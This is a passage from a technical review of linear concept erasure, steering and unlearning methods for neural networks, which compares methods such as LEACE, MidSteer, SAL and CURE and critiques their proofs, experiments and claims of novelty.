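Step 2 roughly halved the leakage, so differences in spread account for much of what LEACE misses. The remaining steps helped most with gender, reducing average leakage from 14.8 points to 1.0. They added nothing for sycophancy, which the first two steps had already removed. On photographs of faces, when the properties to preserve were the five attributes most correlated with the target, MANCE++ stayed within the one-point limit for 19 of 40 attributes, compared with 2 for Obliviator.

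These scores may understate the leakage. The network that measured it had 128 hidden units, while the one that guided the edit had 512, and the Obliviator experiment shows that an RBF classifier can recover information that a neural network misses. Avitan and colleagues also selected the best round for each method by its test results, which favours methods with many rounds. Because they measured leakage over whole datasets, gender could still be predictable among people of the same profession.

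The comparison without local PCA is also less informative than it looks, because it replaced the individual step sizes with their average. MANCE uses a large multiplier when an activation has a small component along the edit direction. Applying the average multiplier to every activation would probably move some much too far, which could explain part of the damage.

MANCE is much slower than LEACE. In one test, MANCE took about eight minutes to fit and apply, while LEACE took under four seconds. Editing a new activation with MANCE also requires searching for its neighbours.

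### When is linear removal enough?

Nonlinear leakage may not matter if everything after the edit is linear. Suppose an employer's model predicts salaries as a weighted sum of the coordinates of edited activations. If two groups have the same mean activation after the edit, their average predicted salaries are equal, whatever the weights. Linear removal is enough for this purpose, provided that the guarantee also holds for people outside the fitting data and nobody else gets access to the activations.

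A cut-off is enough to break the condition. In the one-coordinate example, selecting everyone with $x$ above 1.57 picks out 6 per cent of the first class and 30 per cent of the second. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the yes-or-no output of a linear classifier cannot leak a guarded two-class attribute. But they assume that the activations are guarded against predictors that make hard decisions, a stronger requirement than the one in *LEACE*. The example does not meet this requirement, because the cut-off predicts the class correctly 62 per cent of the time.

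A linear classifier with more than two outputs can completely recover a concept that has been linearly erased. For example, suppose the activations form four equally common clusters centred at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the concept is present when the two coordinates have the same sign. Both class means are zero, so no linear predictor of the concept can beat a constant guess. But a four-class linear classifier whose weight vectors equal the cluster centres identifies every cluster, and therefore the concept. It can do this because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though each score is linear in the activation. A language model's output layer also compares scores, for thousands of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this undermines an earlier argument that the output layer cannot recover linearly erased information.

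The condition fails outright in earlier layers because MLP modules are nonlinear. For example, two ReLU units that output $\max(x,0)$ and $\max(-x,0)$ add up to $|x|$. In the one-coordinate example, $|x|$ averages 0.80 in the first class and 2.39 in the second, so the next layer's activations would again contain linear information about the label. Concept scrubbing deals with this by applying LEACE at every layer.

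### What stays in an unlearned language model?

Researchers usually judge unlearning by a model's answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues also examined the activations. They tested gradient-based unlearning rather than spectral edits, but the concern that activations may retain the information also applies to methods such as OBU, because editing a layer's attention output matrix does not delete what the residual stream already contains.

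Let $W$ be the output matrix that turns the last activation into a score for each token. The next-token probabilities depend only on differences between scores. If all entries of $Wv$ are equal for some direction $v$, adding any multiple of $v$ to the activation leaves these probabilities unchanged. The activation could therefore store a fact along $v$ without affecting the next-token prediction.

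Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a more general result for a fact $S$ in a context. Let $\mu_S$ be the average position along $v$ for each value of $S$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the most that any entry of $Wv$ differs from some common value. Then the mutual information between the fact and the next token, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, satisfies

$$I(S;\text{token}\mid\text{context}) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

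while the activation's information about the fact has a lower bound that does not depend on $\varepsilon$:

$$I(S;\text{activation}) \ge \tfrac12\log\big(1+N(\mu_S)/\tau^2\big).$$

Here $N(\mu_S)$ measures how spread out $\mu_S$ is, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise along $v$.

The theorem assumes that this noise is independent of the context and the fact. But in the paper's set-up the context determines the activation, so the noise is a function of the context and the fact and can be independent of them only if it is constant. The simpler argument about $v$ does not need this assumption, but it shows only that hidden storage is possible, not that unlearning methods cause it.

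To measure leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix for each layer on 80 per cent of the forget set's questions and answers, and tested it on the rest. The forget sets covered news articles, invented biographies and hazardous biology. Most unlearned models leaked more through the new matrices than through their own answers. For example, one model gave the wrong year for a party described in a news article, but a matrix trained on layer 28 produced the right one.

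The study doesn't describe a control model that had never seen the forget set, so it is unclear how much of this knowledge came from the model and how much from training the new matrices. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, each matrix has over 130 million weights. The biographies test has 400 questions about only 20 authors, so some authors probably appear in both the training and test questions.

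The models' behaviour also suggests incomplete forgetting. The scores below, from the news test, measure overlap with the true text or answer on a scale from 0 to 100. "Retrained" is the score after brief further training on part of the forget set, and "64 samples" measures leakage when the model answers 64 times.

| Method | Article text | Article text, retrained | Facts | Facts, retrained | 64 samples |
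|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – | 96.4 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 90.9 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 | 92.0 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 | 83.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 | 80.6 |

These tests need the same control. After retraining, the model unlearned with SimNPO reproduced the articles better than it had before unlearning, so the retraining must have taught it new material as well as restoring the old. With 64 attempts, a model can also guess some answers correctly, such as a year.

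PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, trains extra output matrices during unlearning and penalises the model when those matrices predict the forget set well. It resisted retraining best, but by a smaller margin than the paper's text suggests. The text gives reductions of 61 and 19 per cent relative to SAM, whereas the reductions calculated from the table's scores are 35 and 10 per cent.

### Does overlap make damage unavoidable?

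Stronger removal often harms related concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, also from September 2026, try to prove that this is unavoidable in image models when concepts overlap. They define a concept's region $R_c$ as the set of activations, at one layer and denoising step, from prompts whose images show the concept. Let $R_c^{(\rho)}$ contain every point within a distance $\rho$ of that region. The overlap of a target concept $u$ is the share of its enlarged region that other concepts' regions also cover:

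$$\kappa = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\Big(R_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c\ne u} R_c^{(\rho)}\Big)}{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_u^{(\rho)}\big)}.$$

Suppose that after the edit no prompt produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Let $\gamma$ be a limit on the average distance that the edit moves activations for other concepts. The theorem states that

$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

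where $L$ limits how much the probability of a concept can change per unit of movement in activation space.

Both steps of the proof have problems. The first step is the claim that the target's activations must move by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, since the probability of the target has to fall from 1 to $\varepsilon$. The second is the claim that at least a share $\kappa$ of prompts for other concepts lie in the overlap and must move just as far.

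The first step requires $L$ to hold when comparing the edited model with the original, but Wang and colleagues estimated $L$ only by varying prompts in the original model. An edit to a later layer could remove the target without changing the measured activations, in which case no finite $L$ exists and the bound is uninformative.

The second step is wrong because it uses a share of the target's region as if it were a share of other concepts' prompts. The estimated overlap for horses is 0.81, and it comes almost entirely from seven related concepts, such as ponies and donkeys. The experiments use 65 concepts, so if prompts are spread evenly over the other 64, at most about 11 per cent of them can fall in the overlap, not 81 per cent.

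Activations in the overlap do not have to move either. Suppose horse activations lie on the line from $(0,0.1)$ to $(10,0.1)$ and donkey activations on the line from $(0,-0.1)$ to $(10,-0.1)$. With $\rho=1$, the overlap is about 0.90. If the probability of a horse is 1 on the upper line and 0 on the lower one, $L=5$ is large enough. An edit that sets the second coordinate to $-0.1$ removes all horses and leaves every donkey activation unchanged, but the theorem would require donkey activations to move by at least 0.18 on average.

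The experiments show a trade-off in existing methods, although the proof does not establish that overlap makes damage unavoidable. Wang and colleagues tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. The table gives average percentages for six of the methods. Indirect prompts describe the target's usual surroundings without naming it, such as a jockey at a racetrack. "Related concepts kept" is recognition accuracy relative to the original model.

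| Method | Target removed, named prompts | Target still appears, indirect prompts | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

None of the 13 methods removed the target from more than 90 per cent of images while keeping more than 80 per cent of related concepts. TRUST, which fine-tunes only parts of the network associated with the target, came close, removing the target from 94.2 per cent of images and keeping 76.4 per cent of related concepts.

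The evidence that more overlap causes more damage is weaker. Related concepts kept 32 per cent of their original accuracy after STEREO removed castles (estimated overlap 0.27), but only 2 per cent after it removed dogs (0.89). Across five further targets and four methods, however, the average fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 per cent as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83. The estimate also depends on the denoising step. For castles it was 0.27 at step 25 and 0.77 at step 10, although the ranking of concepts changed little. The overlap estimate may therefore help identify concepts that are hard to remove cleanly, but it cannot predict how much damage an edit will do.

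## Do steering, attribute removal and unlearning solve the same problem?

Steering, attribute removal and unlearning use such similar algebra that one formula covers several of their edits. But they have different criteria for success, and an edit can fully succeed at one task while doing almost nothing for another.

### Projecting out a steering vector

The best argument for treating them as one problem comes from *MidSteer*. Its theory covers steering that removes or reverses each activation's component along a steering vector, instead of adding a fixed vector. With $s$ as the difference of means for a concept, the two edits are

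$$\text{projection: } h \mapsto h - (s^\top h)\,s, \qquad \text{reflection: } h \mapsto h - 2(s^\top h)\,s.$$

The paper proves that the projection is exactly LEACE when the activations have mean zero and identity covariance. Under the same conditions, the reflection is the smallest affine edit that exactly reverses the activations' covariance with the concept, so it optimally swaps the concept and its absence.

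The first result follows from the LEACE formula for a label with two values,

$$x \mapsto x - a\,\frac{a^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)}{a^\top C^{-1}a}.$$

Setting $\mu=0$ and $C=I$ leaves $x - a\,a^\top x/\|a\|^2$. The cross-covariance $a$ equals $pq\,s$, where $p$ and $q$ are the shares of examples with and without the concept. The factor $pq$ cancels, so the edit is

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{s\,s^\top x}{\|s\|^2}.$$

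This matches the projection only if $s$ has length one. The paper calls rescaling $s$ to unit length optional when it defines $s$, but its proof relies on it. For $s$ of length $\ell$, the projection formula multiplies the component along $s$ by $1-\ell^2$. With two equally common classes, $\ell$ can be anything up to 2, even when the activations are standardised. The formula keeps 75 per cent of the component it should delete at $\ell=0.5$, and at $\ell\approx1.41$ it reverses the component, which makes the edit a swap.

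The conditions on the mean and covariance matter less. Projecting out the rescaled difference of means is the same edit as Mean Projection, which achieves linear guardedness for any covariance. The conditions are needed only to make this the smallest such edit, and for that it is enough that $s$ is an eigenvector of $C$ and orthogonal to the mean. The running example does not meet this condition, so the projection changes the activations by 2, while LEACE changes them by only 1.56.

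### One formula for erasing, swapping and replacing

LEACE-Switch extends the reflection to activations with any covariance. LEACE deletes the whitened coordinates that covary with the label, and LEACE-Switch flips their signs instead:

$$x \mapsto x - 2W^{-1}\,\Pi\,W(x-\mu).$$

In the running example, this reverses the cross-covariance from $(1,0)$ to $(-1,0)$ with a mean squared change of 6.2, compared with 8 for the plain reflection.

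A flip works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. LEACE-Switch also assumes that every example belongs to one of the two concepts. The MidSteer method drops both restrictions. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the cross-covariances of the activations with the source concept and the target concept. MidSteer requires the edited activations to covary with the source as the original ones did with the target. For one pair of concepts, the smallest affine edit that does this is

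$$x \mapsto x + (a_2-a_1)\,\frac{a_1^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)}{a_1^\top C^{-1}a_1}.$$

With $a_2=0$ the formula becomes LEACE. If the two concepts split the dataset between them, then $a_2=-a_1$ and it becomes LEACE-Switch.

The family is larger than the paper claims. Many edits for a single concept have the form

$$x \mapsto x + (t-a)\,w^\top(x-\mu), \qquad w^\top a = 1,$$

which sends the concept's direction $a$ to a chosen vector $t$. The vector $w$ determines how much of the concept the edit detects in each activation. Erasure sets $t$ to zero. LEACE picks the $w$ that keeps the average change smallest, and SPLINCE does the same while also requiring $w$ to be orthogonal to the task's cross-covariance. The null-space edit by Zhang and colleagues fits too, with $\mu=0$, the target's embedding as $a$, its neutral replacement as $t$, and a $w$ orthogonal to everything on the list of preserved embeddings.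 An attribute-removal method and an unlearning method can therefore differ only in their choice of $t$ and $w$.

MidSteer's constraint doesn't guarantee that the average activation for one concept moves to the average for another, because it matches covariances, which depend on how common each concept is. If motorcycles are half as common as horses in the data, the average horse activation moves only halfway from the overall mean to the average motorcycle activation. The average motorcycle activation stays in place only if $a_1^\top C^{-1}a_2$ is zero.

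Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, unify erasure methods by describing each one with a score and a target for that score. For LEACE, the score is the length of the cross-covariance after the edit, and the target is zero. For RLACE, the score is how much the best logistic classifier improves on a constant guess. They warn that two methods with the same score and target may not produce the same transformation. For example, SAL and LEACE both reduce the cross-covariance to zero, but SAL damaged LLaMA's predictions far more.

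### Turning horses into motorcycles

The *MidSteer* experiments compared the three swaps on SDXL, a text-to-image model, applying each swap to the output of every cross-attention layer. They used prompts from 80 templates and generated ten images for each. The table gives CLIP scores for the two words.

| Edit | Horse prompts: "horse" | Horse prompts: "motorcycle" | Motorcycle prompts: "horse" | Motorcycle prompts: "motorcycle" |
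|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 70.7 |
| Reflection | 52.1 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 52.9 |
| LEACE-Switch | 51.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 | 53.3 |
| MidSteer | 51.2 | 68.7 | 51.9 | 70.7 |

All three edits replaced the horses, but only MidSteer left the motorcycles alone. The reflection also altered pictures of cows more than the other two, as expected from an edit that ignores the covariance.

The results on language models were weaker. Gaintseva and colleagues used MidSteer to try to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B Chat, on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. The toxicity score fell from 0.371 to 0.281 without a loss of helpfulness, but only when they multiplied the edit by five. At a strength of one, where the edit meets its own constraint, toxicity was 0.388. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it went from 0.265 without the edit to 0.283 at that strength. The scores vary erratically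 with strength, so these small increases may be noise, but the strength derived from the theory did not reduce toxicity in either model.

### Where the tasks come apart

An erasure test in the same paper shows the difference between removing information and changing behaviour. Gaintseva and colleagues used LEACE to erase the concept of a horse from the attention outputs of three language models, scaling the subtracted part by a strength $\beta$. Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10 for relevance to the animal named in the prompt. The first row of the table follows from the formula, since the edit multiplies the cross-covariance by $1-\beta$.

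| | No edit | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=2$ | $\beta=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-covariance, relative to the original | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Llama 2 7B, horses | 8.6 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, cows | 8.4 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, horses | 8.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, cows | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, horses | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, cows | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

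LEACE removes all linear information about horses only at $\beta=1$, but at that strength it failed to steer the models, which kept writing about horses as before. At $\beta=3$ they mostly stopped, but that edit is invertible and so erases no information. A refitted linear classifier could detect the concept in the edited outputs as well as before the edit.

$\beta=1$ probably did so little for two reasons. The prompts contain the word "horse", and the residual stream still carries that word past the edited attention outputs. The researchers also estimated the edit from only the last token of each prompt, while an edit to the weights acts on every token. In SDXL, the prompt reaches the image mainly through cross-attention, and the researchers used the activations of all image patches. There, $\beta=1$ lowered the horse score from 71.0 to 57.1, most of the way to 51.8, the score for pictures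 of motorcycles.

Ordinary steering has the opposite problem: it can strongly change the text without removing any information. It adds the same vector to every activation, which moves both class means equally and leaves the activations' covariance with the label unchanged.

Erasing an attribute also doesn't steer a model towards a desired value of it. Singh and colleagues note that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from harmless text might produce more toxic text. LEACE moves the means of both groups to the overall mean, so it shifts harmless activations towards toxic ones. Singh and colleagues instead equalise the means by moving only the toxic activations.

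Steering must also leave the text fluent and relevant. Linear guardedness has no such requirement, so setting every activation to zero is enough to achieve guardedness.

Unlike steering and attribute removal, unlearning must also work on inputs chosen by a user who wants the forgotten material back. LEACE and MidSteer control averages over a distribution of examples, but such a user can choose an input that was never sampled. If a rewording expresses the concept along a direction 30 degrees from the deleted one, half of its length survives the projection. This may partly explain why CURE erased artists' styles much less thoroughly when Moon and colleagues used more varied prompts. Unlearning can also appear successful when an edit has only steered the model. OBU made Qwen refuse hazardous requests more often, but Qwen kept nearly all of its hazard-related knowledge.

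### The methods side by side

In the table, "guarantee" means a property proved mathematically for the edited layer. None of these guarantees extends to the text or images the whole model produces.

| Method | Matrix decomposed | Labels needed | Quantity optimised | What is preserved | Centring | Type of filter | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | Cross-covariance of activations and attribute | Attribute | Covariance with the attribute along the deleted directions | Everything orthogonal to those directions | Assumed, probably not applied | All-or-nothing | Linear guardedness if it deletes every direction with a non-zero singular value |
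| LEACE | Covariance, then whitened cross-covariance | Attribute | Smallest mean squared change | The mean, and whitened coordinates that do not covary with the attribute | Yes | All-or-nothing after whitening | Linear guardedness with the smallest affine edit |
| SPLINCE | As LEACE, plus whitened cross-covariance with the task | Attribute and task | Smallest change under two constraints | Covariance with the task | Yes | All-or-nothing, oblique even after whitening | Linear guardedness and unchanged task covariance |
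| PCA steering | Covariance of prompt differences | Contrasting prompts, and a few labels for the sign | Variance of the differences | Distances between activations | Can remove the concept unless signs alternate | Keeps one direction and adds it as a fixed vector | None |
| SEA | Cross-covariances of neutral with positive and negative activations | Good and bad answers | Covariance with positive activations, and lack of it with negative ones | Overall size of each coordinate | Assumed | Sum of two all-or-nothing projections | None |
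| Contrastive Covariance Steering | Target's scatter minus the other classes' average | Several concept classes | Target scatter relative to the others | Distances between activations, if the added vector has a fixed length | On the grand mean | All-or-nothing, applied to the steering vector | None |
| CURE | Second moments of forget and retain embeddings | Forget prompts, optional retain prompts | Removal of forget directions outside the retain subspace | Retain directions, approximately | No | Graded | None |
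| Null-space editing (Zhang and colleagues) | Second moment of preserved embeddings | Target, replacement and preserved prompts | Smallest weight change | Outputs for all preserved embeddings | No | All-or-nothing, applied to the weight change | Exact replacement of the target and exact preservation of the list |

Three assumptions largely decide whether a method that works for one of these tasks will work for another.

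Linearity has a different meaning in each task, so evidence for it in one sense is weak evidence for it in the others. For attribute removal, it means that only linear predictors will try to recover the attribute. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical edit can stop nonlinear predictors without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the attribute in encrypted form. For steering, linearity means that behaviour changes in proportion to the strength of the edit. The horse experiment contradicts this, since Llama's score fell by 0.1 between no edit and $\beta=1$, and by 4.8 between $\beta=2$ and $\beta=3$. For unlearning, linearity means that a concept lies along the same few directions however a user phrases the request.

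The examples used to fit an edit must also resemble the inputs it will be applied to. More data helps only up to a point. When Gaintseva and colleagues varied the number of prompts used to estimate the covariance matrix for Llama 2 7B, MidSteer's results stopped changing much at about 5,000. Adding more final prompt tokens won't show how a concept appears in the middle of an answer. A close match matters least for steering, which needs one useful direction that a few dozen pairs may be enough to find, and most for unlearning, where one missed wording can bring the concept back.

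The third assumption is that the edit overlaps little with what must stay. When LEACE was used to erase horses from SDXL, raising the strength from 1 to 5 lowered the score for cows from 72.3 to 56.4 but barely changed the scores for pigs and motorcycles. For attribute removal, Pont and Garth report a severe case on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the type of bird is correlated with the background. Erasing the background with LEACE reduced accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 56.5 to 13.7 per cent. SPLINCE, which is meant to protect the task, also scored 13.7 per cent. The theorem by Holstege and colleagues predicts equal scores if the bird classifier was refitted without a penalty on large weights, since both methods delete the same direction.

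Pont and Garth raised the figure to 74.5 per cent by training a transformation to separate the bird from the background before applying LEACE. An invertible linear transformation could not have achieved this with an unpenalised classifier, because LEACE would have deleted the same information as before. The transformation must therefore have been nonlinear or have discarded information itself, so the improvement came from changing the representation rather than choosing a better projection.

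## How much of each method is new?

The matrix algebra behind these methods is mostly decades old, so using an SVD does not by itself make a method new. A method can have a new objective, a new theorem or a new algorithm, or it can apply known tools to a new problem. An algorithm counts as new only if it produces edits that no earlier procedure would, so a formula that matches an older one after rescaling, or that keeps the directions the older one discards, does not count. Nobody can search every field, so "new" means only that none of the likely predecessors matches.

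### Comparing two sets of variables

Pearson's 1901 PCA analyzes a single set of variables. SAL and LEACE compare two sets, the activations and the labels, and statisticians have had methods for that since at least the 1930s. Hotelling's 1936 canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* traces CCA back further, to Camille Jordan in 1875. In 1958, Ledyard Tucker published inter-battery factor analysis, which decomposes the table of correlations between two batteries of psychological tests. Partial least squares (PLS), which Herman Wold developed from the 1960s onwards, uses a similar decomposition to predict one set of variables from another.

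All of these techniques look for vectors $a$ and $b$ that maximise $a^\top A b$, where $A$ is the cross-covariance matrix. They differ in what they hold fixed:

$$\text{Tucker and PLS: } a^\top a = b^\top b = 1, \qquad \text{CCA: } a^\top C a = b^\top \Sigma_{zz}\, b = 1.$$

Fixing the lengths leads to the SVD of $A$, which SAL uses. Fixing the variances leads to an SVD after whitening, and LEACE also works with whitened activations. For a label with two values, the CCA direction is the same as Fisher's linear discriminant, which also dates from 1936. In the running example, PLS finds $(1,0)$, while CCA and Fisher's discriminant find a multiple of $(9,-2)$.

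### SAL keeps what partial least squares discards

Let the columns of $U_k$ be the top $k$ left singular vectors of $A$. The parts of an activation that the two methods keep are

$$\text{PLS: } U_kU_k^\top x, \qquad \text{SAL: } (I-U_kU_k^\top)\,x,$$

which add up to $x$. The match is exact for the version of PLS that takes all its directions from one SVD. The more common regression version recomputes the matrix after each direction, so only its first direction is certain to agree.

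Shao and colleagues present this reversal as the main idea of SAL. They compare SAL with three older techniques (CCA, PCA and latent semantic analysis) but not with PLS, which is closer to SAL than any of them because it decomposes the same matrix without whitening.

SAL is therefore a new application of PLS that removes the directions PLS would keep. The kernel version also has a precursor, kernel PLS, from around 2001, which likewise uses eigenvectors of a product of two kernel matrices. AMSAL is closer to being a new algorithm because it infers which label belongs to which example, while PLS requires that pairing as input.

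SAL also inherits a weakness from PLS. Multiplying one coordinate by ten multiplies its covariance with the label by ten, though it leaves the correlations in CCA unchanged. The order in which SAL ranks directions therefore depends on the units, which matters whenever SAL deletes fewer directions than the rank of $A$.

SEA uses both halves of the decomposition. Its positive projection keeps the strongest directions that neutral and positive activations share, as PLS would. Its negative projection is SAL with negative activations in place of labels. Each SVD solves a known problem. The sum of the two projections solves neither problem, so the combination counts as a new algorithm, though SEA has no theorem explaining what the sum achieves.

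### LEACE is a regression on a predicted label

The version of LEACE that uses each example's true label is an ordinary regression residual:

$$x - \mathrm{Cov}(x,z)\,\mathrm{Var}(z)^{-1}(z-\nu).$$

Economists have used such residuals since at least 1933, when Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh analysed how to remove a time trend from a regression.

Standard LEACE, which does not need the label, has the same form. First predict the label from the activation by least squares, which gives $\hat z = \nu + A^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Then regress the activation on that prediction and keep the residual:

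$$x - \mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat z)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)^{-1}(\hat z-\nu).$$

Since $\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat z)=A$ and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat z)=A^\top C^{-1}A$, this expands to

$$x - A\,(A^\top C^{-1}A)^{-1}A^\top C^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

which is the LEACE formula with the whitening multiplied out. (A pseudoinverse replaces the inverse where necessary.)

In the running example, the predicted label is proportional to Fisher's score $s = 9x_1-2x_2$. The score has variance 126, covariance 14 with $x_1$, and covariance 0 with $x_2$. Regression therefore subtracts $s/9$ from $x_1$, leaving $\tfrac29x_2$, and does not change $x_2$. LEACE gave the same result earlier.

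So the edit consists of two textbook regressions. One of the two proofs in *LEACE* comes close to this view by treating each coordinate as a random variable and projecting it onto the variables that have no covariance with the label. None of the paper's 44 references is about regression residuals, though one is a set of lecture notes on the geometry of random variables.

The theorem has a much stronger claim to being new. Belrose and colleagues call the link between linear guardedness and equal class means "a previously unnoticed equivalence". They note that the corresponding result for squared error was already well known, then extend it to every convex loss for class labels and show which affine edits achieve linear guardedness. They name SAL, Mean Projection and fair PCA as the closest earlier work. Concept scrubbing is also a new algorithm, because editing one layer changes the data used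 to fit the edit for the next.

The CCA view suggests a variation on LEACE, which deletes every direction with a non-zero canonical correlation. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* deletes only the directions whose correlation is above a threshold. With a threshold just above zero and no regularisation, the two methods are the same.

An example from that paper shows why the threshold matters. A "raw" embedding and an "expert" embedding share four factors, with correlations of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and the aim is to remove only the first two. LEACE removes all four, while a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes exactly the first two. Regressing the raw embedding on the expert one removes the first factor but leaves a noisy copy of the second, from which a linear predictor can still explain $1-0.7^2=51$ per cent of that factor's variance.

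### Null spaces in signal processing and speaker recognition

INLP, SPLINCE and the null-space weight edits all begin by choosing what a matrix should send to zero. In a paper on language models that also take images, You, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models*, trace this idea to signal processing, citing Behrens and Scharf (1994) among others. Engineers there use oblique projections to block interference from a known direction $s$ without distorting a signal along another direction $h$:

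$$Es=0, \qquad Eh=h.$$

SPLINCE has the same two constraints, $PA=0$ and $PT=T$, with the protected attribute as the interference and the task as the signal. It adds a rule for choosing among the matrices that satisfy both, which is to take the one that changes the activations least on average.

Speaker recognition has a close match for the PCA methods. A recording depends on the telephone as well as the speaker, so in the mid-2000s researchers developed nuisance attribute projection to remove the telephone's influence. They took pairs of recordings of the same speaker over different channels and looked for the projection that brings each pair closest together:

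$$\min_U \sum_{(i,j)} \|(I-UU^\top)(x_i-x_j)\|^2.$$

The solution is to delete the top eigenvectors of

$$\sum_{(i,j)} (x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^\top.$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the matrix that Bolukbasi and colleagues built in 2016 from pairs such as "she" and "he", with gender in place of the telephone. When LAT matches prompts and alternates the signs of their differences, it uses the same matrix with each difference rescaled to unit length. But it uses the top direction to detect or steer a concept instead of deleting it. LAT's application is therefore the new part, including the use of contrasting prompts to make a chat model vary in something like honesty.

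### Contrastive Covariance Steering and contrastive PCA

Contrastive PCA, which Abid and colleagues introduced in 2018, finds directions of high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. It takes the top eigenvectors of $C_t - rC_b$, where $C_t$ and $C_b$ are the target and background covariance matrices.

The matrix in Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) splits into two parts:

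$$D_t = \big(C_t - r\,\overline{C_c}\big) + \big(\delta_t\delta_t^\top - r\,\overline{\delta_c\delta_c^\top}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages over the other classes. The first bracket is the contrastive PCA matrix with an average of several backgrounds. The second appears because CCS measures scatter around the grand mean instead of around each class's own mean. Using several backgrounds does not change the kind of problem. Pooling equal numbers of examples from the other classes and computing one scatter matrix around the grand mean would give the same $D_t$.

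Xenos and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They cite Pearson, Fisher and contrastive PCA, as well as a 2023 paper by Oldfield and colleagues that had already extended the contrastive idea to several competing factors. Yannis Panagakis and Ioannis Patras worked on both that paper and CCS. Xenos and colleagues distinguish CCS from Fisher's discriminant on the grounds that CCS learns a separate subspace for each target.

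The new part of CCS is its last step, $v=UU^\top\delta_t$. Contrastive PCA returns a subspace, usually for exploring data, whereas CCS uses the subspace to filter a steering vector. CCS is a small new algorithm made from known parts, with no new theorem.

Some evidence also suggests that the extra backgrounds help in practice. Xenos and colleagues tested CCS on 20 AxBench concepts, first with only the benchmark's ordinary responses as the background and then with up to 50 other concepts added. Five to ten extra concepts gave most of the improvement. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 extra concepts and declined with 50. But adding concepts also changes the grand mean, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the contrastive matrix.

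### Unlearning borrows from continual learning

A network that learns tasks one after another tends to forget the earlier ones. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this, and the retain subspaces used in unlearning come directly from their methods.

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021), by Saha, Garg and Roy, starts from a fact about gradients. For a linear layer with weights $B$, inputs $x_i$ and a squared error loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is

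$$G = \sum_i e_i x_i^\top,$$

where $e_i$ is the output error on example $i$. Every row of $G$ is a combination of the inputs, so the updates stay in the subspace that the inputs span. To protect an old task, one can therefore compute an SVD of its activations and remove that subspace from each new gradient:

$$G \;\mapsto\; G(I-P_r).$$

This is the same factor that Zhang and colleagues and Ronchetti use to confine their unlearning edits. Deep Unlearning uses it too. Written as a change to the weights, its edit is

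$$D = -BP_f(I-P_r).$$

The methods differ in the part before the brackets, which continual learning obtains by training on a new task and Deep Unlearning sets to $-BP_f$ without training.

Kodge and colleagues say they draw on gradient projection, and one of them, Gobinda Saha, is the first author of the 2021 gradient projection paper. They describe their method as gradient-free, with a "novel" single-step weight update, though they acknowledge that selective synaptic dampening also works in one step. They also say that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to show class unlearning on ImageNet with a state-of-the-art transformer. It is fair to call the gradient-free update a new algorithm, because the older methods protect a subspace during learning and would not produce an edit that makes a model forget.

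Deep Unlearning's graded weights have a precedent in the same line of work. Gradient Projection Memory blocks every protected direction completely. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023), by Saha and Roy, assigns each direction an importance $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, based on its singular value, and multiplies the gradient along it by $1-\lambda$. A parameter $\alpha$ controls the weights, which all approach 1 as it grows. Deep Unlearning has a parameter with the same name and the same limit. The main difference in behaviour is that the 2023 method always gives the strongest direction a weight of 1, while Deep Unlearning does so only if that direction accounts for all the activation energy. Kodge and colleagues cite Saha and Roy among related work, but not where they introduce their own weights.

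### Is the graded weight a conceptor?

Deep Unlearning and CURE give a direction with share $\rho$ of the squared singular values the weight

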